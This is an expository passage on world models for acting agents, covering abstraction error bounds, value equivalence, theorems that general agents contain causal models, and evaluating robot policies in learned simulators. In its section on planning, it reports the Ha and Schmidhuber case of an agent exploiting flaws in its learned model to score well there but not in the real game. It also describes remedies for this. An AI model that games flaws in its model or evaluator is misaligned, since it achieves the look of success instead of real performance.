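This depends on stability. The leak halves any difference before the next rounding error is added. If the tank did not leak and gained 1.05 litres a minute, a model that always rounded up would be wrong by 5 litres after 100 minutes. For models that add new errors at every step, the usual requirement is incremental stability, meaning that two runs with the same inputs approach each other wherever they started. Girard and Pappas prove error bounds by finding a function of both states that limits the difference between the outputs and does not increase as the two systems respond to each other. Engineers use similar functions, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that a system is stable.

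A tilted domino near its tipping point is not incrementally stable. If two dominoes have almost the same tilt, one may fall flat while the other rocks back upright, so the small difference between them grows. No model that rounds the tilt can guarantee a small error in such cases. An engineer can exclude these cases by considering only dominoes that start upright and at rest, or use a model that allows both results.

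### One-sided abstraction

A model that allows several results can support a proof of safety even if it can't predict which of them will occur. Replace F_a with a function G_a that gives a set of possible next model states, and require only that the real one is always in the set:

φ(T_a(s)) ∈ G_a(φ(s)) for every micro-state s and action a

A one-sided abstraction is a model that allows everything the system can do, but may also allow things the system cannot do. So if no sequence of states in the model leads to an unsafe state, no sequence in the real system does either, provided that φ never maps a safe and an unsafe micro-state to the same model state.

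The two-entry domino model can use this for the action that moves the middle domino 10 mm away from the first, for which no F_a is correct. The move can only widen the first gap and narrow the second, so G_a allows the first entry to change only from "yes" to "no" and the second only from "no" to "yes". Suppose the robot starts with a barrier in the first gap and must never let a push on the first domino topple the third. The first entry starts as "no" and stays "no" however often the robot makes this move, so the push never reaches the second domino and cannot topple the third.

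The proof covers every row with this first entry, whatever its exact widths, although the model is not veridical for the move. However, some safe rows fail the test. The loose and tight rows both start as (yes, yes), but after the move a push topples only one domino in the loose row and all three in the tight one. The model has to allow both results, so it can't be used to prove that the loose row is safe. In the extreme case, a model that allows every next state always satisfies the one-sided condition but can't be used to prove anything useful.

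A safety proof can also use an approximate model if it leaves a margin for error. If the tank holds 3 litres and a model with a precision of 0.1 litre never predicts more than 2.8 litres, the tank can't overflow.

Claims that the robot can achieve something do not carry over in the same way. In the model, the move from (yes, yes) can stop a fall at the first gap, but in the tight row it doesn't. To show that a plan will work, an engineer has to check that it succeeds for every result the model allows, and that the model includes every result that can really occur.

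## What an acting agent needs from its model

A model with errors can still support good decisions, so an engineer has to know which errors matter. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue that robots and other embodied agents need "veridical" world models, meaning models that capture a system's laws well enough to predict what different actions would have done. In their example, a model should predict that a cup will break if a robot skips the "open the drawer" step. The model doesn't need to include the cup's color.

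Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that an agent forms a causal model in order to act. So for complex environments, they think researchers should care less about guarantees of finding the true model and more about "good enough" models that are simple, learnable and useful. They also point out that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason with an internal model.

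### Models that only have to get values right

Many planning methods use a model only to calculate Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the update at a state is

expected next reward + γ × expected v of the next state

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if both give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The models may still predict different next states.

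For example, suppose an action leaves a row of dominoes in which a push will topple either one domino or three, with equal probability. A model predicts that the push will always topple two. If v is the number of dominoes that will fall, its expected value is 2 in both the real system and the model, so a robot that plans with this v plans equally well using the model. But the model is not veridical, because the state it predicts never occurs.

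Grimm and colleagues argue that a small model should use its capacity to represent what is needed for planning. They prove that fitting a model to observed transitions by maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model, even when the engineer's chosen class of models contains one.

This approach also helps explain MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. It searches through possible moves with a learned model that never reconstructs the board or the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error in values. A change to the training based on this result gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

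A value-equivalent model can fail when the goal changes. If the robot earns a reward only when exactly two dominoes fall, the model from the example predicts certain success, but the real chance is zero. Adding this goal's value function to the set rules the model out.

Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly such additions narrow the choice of model. Suppose an environment has 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards. A model of it has 360 free numbers, because each of the 40 state-action pairs needs nine independent probabilities. With m independent policies and k independent functions, at most 10 × (40 − mk) free numbers remain. With four policies, five functions leave at most 200 free numbers. Ten functions leave none, so only the true model is value equivalent.

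Their 2021 paper shows that adding policies alone may not have this effect. A model is proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in a set its correct value for a single reward function. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains all policies, because a model may assign any dynamics to details that never affect the reward. Planning with any of these models is still optimal, because if the model values every policy correctly, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment.

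More goals do force the model towards the truth. Suppose it must give the right values for every policy under every possible reward. A reward of 1 in state x and 0 elsewhere makes a policy's value the expected number of visits to x, with later visits discounted. Let M be the table of these numbers, with a row for each starting state and a column for each x, and let P be the table of the policy's transition probabilities. Counting the starting state as a visit gives

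M = I + γPM, so P = (M − I)M⁻¹/γ

where I is the identity matrix. The values thus determine the transition probabilities exactly.

An agent's goals limit how much detail its model needs. If every reward depends only on which gaps a falling row of dominoes can cross, the model can omit the dominoes' colors. But it may still need the widths of the gaps if the agent is a robot that moves dominoes.

### Useful and veridical perception

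A similar dispute concerns perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution favors perception that is useful rather than true, and compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding its circuits. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues compare an animal that estimates the most probable state of the world and acts on it (the "truth" strategy) with one that estimates only the expected payoff of each option (the "fitness" strategy). They prove that the fitness strategy consistently does better and that its advantage grows with the number of percepts available.

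"Veridical" here describes percepts that match the state of the world, not models that predict the effects of actions. But the argument resembles the one for value equivalence. Suppose pools contain 1 to 9 litres of water, and only those with 4 to 6 litres are good to live in. An animal has just two percepts. If they distinguish "less than 5" from "5 or more", each percept covers both good and bad pools. If they distinguish good pools from bad ones, the animal can always choose correctly.

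This advantage depends on the animal only choosing between pools. Suppose it can also let 3 litres into a pool. Pools with 2 and 8 litres both look bad, but adding 3 litres makes the first good and leaves the second bad. The same percept can lead to different results, so no F_a is correct for this action. An animal that plans several steps ahead therefore needs to perceive more than present payoffs, even if it has only one goal.

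Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply with a different argument in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. A person might want a stick as kindling and later as a weapon, but the stick looks the same both times. A percept that represented only its value as kindling would be little help in a fight. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between payoff-based and veridical perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. The argument doesn't apply to an animal with only one goal, or with senses that adjust to each new goal. Such an animal could still do well with percepts of payoff alone.

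### Agents that adapt to many changes

Two theorems formalize the argument from flexibility. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and the environment. Their two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the variables that determine utility, as when a doctor classifies a scan, and that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.

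Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. The change may set a variable to a fixed value, transform its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, or apply one of several such interventions at random. The theorem concerns agents that decide well after every such change without retraining. For almost all environments, an optimal agent's decisions determine the full causal model of every variable that affects utility, including variables the agent never observes.

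The proof uses random mixtures of interventions to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent bets on whether domino 5 will fall, and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let p be the unknown probability that domino 5 falls when someone makes domino 3 fall. An experimenter tells the agent that somebody will make domino 3 fall with probability q, and will otherwise hold domino 5 up. Domino 5 then falls with probability qp, so the agent should bet on a fall only if qp is above 1/2. If it changes its bet at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. (If p is below 1/2, the experimenter can mix in an intervention that makes domino 5 fall.) Similar questions about other combinations of dominoes reveal which ones affect which.

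The agent need not be perfect. Let δ be its regret, the most it loses compared with the best decision. The wrong bet loses |2qp − 1|, so an agent with a regret of at most 0.02 switches bets when qp is between 0.49 and 0.51. If it switches at q = 0.625, p must be between 0.784 and 0.816. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove a converse, that anyone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can use it to find decisions with a correspondingly small regret.

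The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how much the utility varies without changing its average, and an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to such a variable.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every change to X and Y, because such decisions would reveal which causes which. The theorem assumes good decisions under a very large set of changes, and it excludes agents whose actions alter the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, but the version they proved doesn't cover a robot that moves dominoes.

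### Agents that pursue many goals

The later theorem does cover agents that act on their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails if a robot can permanently break a domino. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

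The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the tray at some point, and pick up a domino in the next step". A goal may include alternative sequences, and completing any one of them achieves it. A goal's depth is the largest number of sub-goals in any one of its sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

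Let p be the real probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the gripper places a domino correctly with probability 0.95. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the model's error on this probability is at most about 0.03. An agent that fails far more often, with δ = 0.9, has the same error bound if it can handle goals of depth 901. An agent therefore needs an accurate model for long goals, even if it usually fails at them.

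An observer can estimate p from the robot's choices. Suppose the robot must try to place a domino 20 times. It can achieve its goal by pressing a left button and then succeeding at most r times, or by pressing a right button and then succeeding more than r times. It should press the button for the more probable result. If p = 0.95, the chance of at most 18 successes is about 0.26, so the robot presses the right button when r = 18. The chance of at most 19 is about 0.64, so it presses the left button when r = 19. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, 19, which gives the estimate 19/20 = 0.95. An imperfect agent might switch at a slightly different r, which adds to the error. The proof needs only a small set of such goals for each transition, not every goal of the given depth.

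The bound is weak for rare events. If the arm jams with probability 0.001, the model of an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 could be wrong by almost 0.005, about five times the real probability. The model may therefore omit the jams entirely, even though they can greatly reduce long-run value if they are permanent.

Agents that optimize only for the next step are a complete exception. Such an agent needs to identify the action most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about any particular transition probability.

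They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average if the agent did well on average, and they became more accurate as it learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the theorem's requirement that the agent do well at every goal is stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

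*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state or choose at random. For a random agent, the theorem requires a failure rate below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which button to press, and then acts well, achieves at least half the best chance of success whatever p is, so p cannot be estimated from its choices. Below this limit, p can still be estimated, but randomness makes the estimate less precise. For the gripper, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound is about 0.04 for a random agent and 0.02 for a deterministic one.

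These theorems improve on the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a good regulator has a deterministic policy, and that such a policy could be to do the same thing in every state.

In the new theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone can calculate the model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues stress that the agent might not use the model to plan. This definition is broad, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, partly because people can regard any policy as containing one. But the result is more informative than a perfect alignment between a flexible map and an untrained neural network. Richens and colleagues use the same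 procedure to calculate the model for every agent and environment, so the procedure cannot supply the transition probabilities.

The recovered model approximately satisfies the random version of the commuting condition for the states in which the goals are expressed. It may not determine every causal relation, because if two parts of the state change together at each step, the transition probabilities can fit either direction of influence between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

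### How planning finds a model's errors

A model with a small average error can still lead a planner to choose bad actions. The planner looks for the action with the highest predicted value, and a prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates it.

Suppose a robot is choosing among 99 unfamiliar plans, each worth 10, and one familiar plan worth 11. Its model predicts the familiar plan's value to within about 0.1. The model's predictions for the unfamiliar plans are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 99 predictions will typically be about 12.5, so the robot will usually choose an unfamiliar plan, expect about 12.5 and get 10. Searching more unfamiliar plans makes this worse, because it gives the planner more overestimates to choose from.

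*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives an early example of an agent exploiting errors in its model. They used a game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network to model the game from recordings of random play, then trained an agent entirely inside that model. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from throwing fireballs, but these did not work in the real game.

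Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, with a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent played almost perfectly inside the model, but in the actual game it scored slightly below the 210 that random play achieved. More randomness made tricks that exploited the model's flaws unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the model hard to learn from. The best setting left the agent less to exploit, though it didn't bring the model's probabilities any closer to the game's.

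Later methods address the problem more directly. According to Wang and colleagues, PETS uses an ensemble of probabilistic models to represent uncertainty during planning, and MBPO limits how many steps ahead the agent predicts, so that errors build up less. MOPO and COMBO, which learn from fixed recordings, use conservative objectives that discourage the agent from relying on doubtful predictions. An agent can also replan after every few real steps, which corrects the model's state before the agent goes far wrong.

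In the example with 100 plans, subtracting twice the standard deviation from each prediction reduces the best unfamiliar plan to about 10.5 and the familiar one to 10.8. The robot then usually makes the right choice. This works only if the robot has an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty. Ensemble members trained on the same data may agree on a wrong prediction. The penalty can also stop the robot from trying an unfamiliar plan that is better.

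### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without capturing the laws that its user has in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' later positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets, and searched for a simple formula that matched those outputs. They found formulas that made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems, rather than Newton's law of gravitation.

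A network can predict a planet's undisturbed orbit without modeling gravity, because the planet follows an almost fixed ellipse and the network can extend the path from earlier positions. To predict what happens when a planet's mass doubles or a rocket pushes it off course, the network would need something equivalent to the law of gravitation. Accurate predictions of undisturbed orbits are therefore weak evidence that the network would be right about interventions.

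The test was indirect, since the network might have encoded the dynamics in a form that a little extra training could not convert into forces. The result is also compatible with the theorems about agents that do well after many changes or at many goals, because the network only had to continue undisturbed orbits.

### Predicting how well real robots will do

Engineers can compare the predictions of a robot's world model with real trials. A policy's success rate in the model should predict its success rate on the real robot, which would let engineers avoid many slow and possibly damaging experiments.

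In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), Quevedo, Liang and Yang ran policies inside a video model that responds to a robot's actions, and used a vision-language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The world model ranked policies correctly, but it underestimated their values when their actions resembled its training data and overestimated them when their actions were unfamiliar. A planner that searched this model for the best action would tend to choose unfamiliar actions because the model overestimates their value.

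*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, reports a larger comparison of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. The team's video model predicted which versions would do better, both in ordinary scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. *Ctrl-World* (2025) describes a model that also ranked policies accurately. Further training on successful attempts generated by the model raised a policy's success rate by 44.7 per cent.

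Correct rankings are enough to choose between existing policies, but not to decide whether one is safe to use. If a model predicts success rates of 60 and 70 per cent for policies that really succeed 30 and 40 per cent of the time, it ranks them correctly. But an engineer who needs a policy that succeeds at least half the time would wrongly approve both.

Wang and colleagues propose separate tests for plausible, controllable and actionable models. The plausibility test measures errors in task-relevant properties, such as positions or contacts, and how they grow with the length of the prediction. The controllability test gives the model different actions from the same starting point and checks that the predicted difference matches real transitions held back from training. The actionability test compares an agent with and without the model, using the same controller and computing budget. To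 pass, the model must change the agent's decisions and improve the results.

A model that succeeds in one way may fail in another. The improvement in policies trained on *Ctrl-World*'s simulated attempts is evidence that the model was actionable for that purpose, but not that it predicts the effect of every action correctly. The controllability test comes closest to measuring veridicality, though a model could correctly predict the difference between two actions' effects while making the same error about both.

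### Recorded actions and their hidden causes

Even a controllability test can mislead if the test data contain only actions that somebody chose for a reason. Wang and colleagues note that training a model on recorded actions does not by itself isolate the effects of those actions, because unobserved conditions may have influenced both the actions and the outcomes. The operator who pushed only carefully checked rows of dominoes produced this kind of data, and testing the model on held-back recordings of the same operator would not reveal the mistake.

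Collecting more such data doesn't help, as with the clinic's records of treatments and recoveries. But Lange and Kording point out that an agent can act and see what happens, which makes causes much easier to learn.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this idea to recordings of several agents acting together. Two neighbouring cars may both start moving because the light turns green, and a model could then learn that one car's movement causes the other's. To distinguish a shared cause from a direct one, Ghosh has each demonstrator act at random with probability σ and otherwise follow its usual policy. In three simulated coordination tasks, a higher σ led to more accurate causal graphs and better predictions for new policies. When the agents behaved adversarially, the error fell by up to a factor of about 100.

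The varied actions mattered more than the causal graph. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better, but the association vanished once Ghosh accounted for σ. A model with no graph did as well when it learned from the same data. The graph helped mainly when the agents saw only part of the state or the layout was new.

Ghosh assumes that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the recorded actions. The domino recordings break this assumption if they omit the gap widths, which influence both the operator's decision and the result. Suppose half of all rows would fall completely when pushed, and the operator pushes exactly those, except that a random choice replaces the operator's with probability σ = 0.2 and pushes half the time. Then 90 per cent of the good rows and 10 per cent of the bad ones are pushed, so 90 per cent of the pushed rows fall completely.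 A model trained on all the pushes would predict 90 per cent for a row that nobody has checked, instead of the true 50. If the recordings mark which pushes were random, those pushes alone give the right answer.
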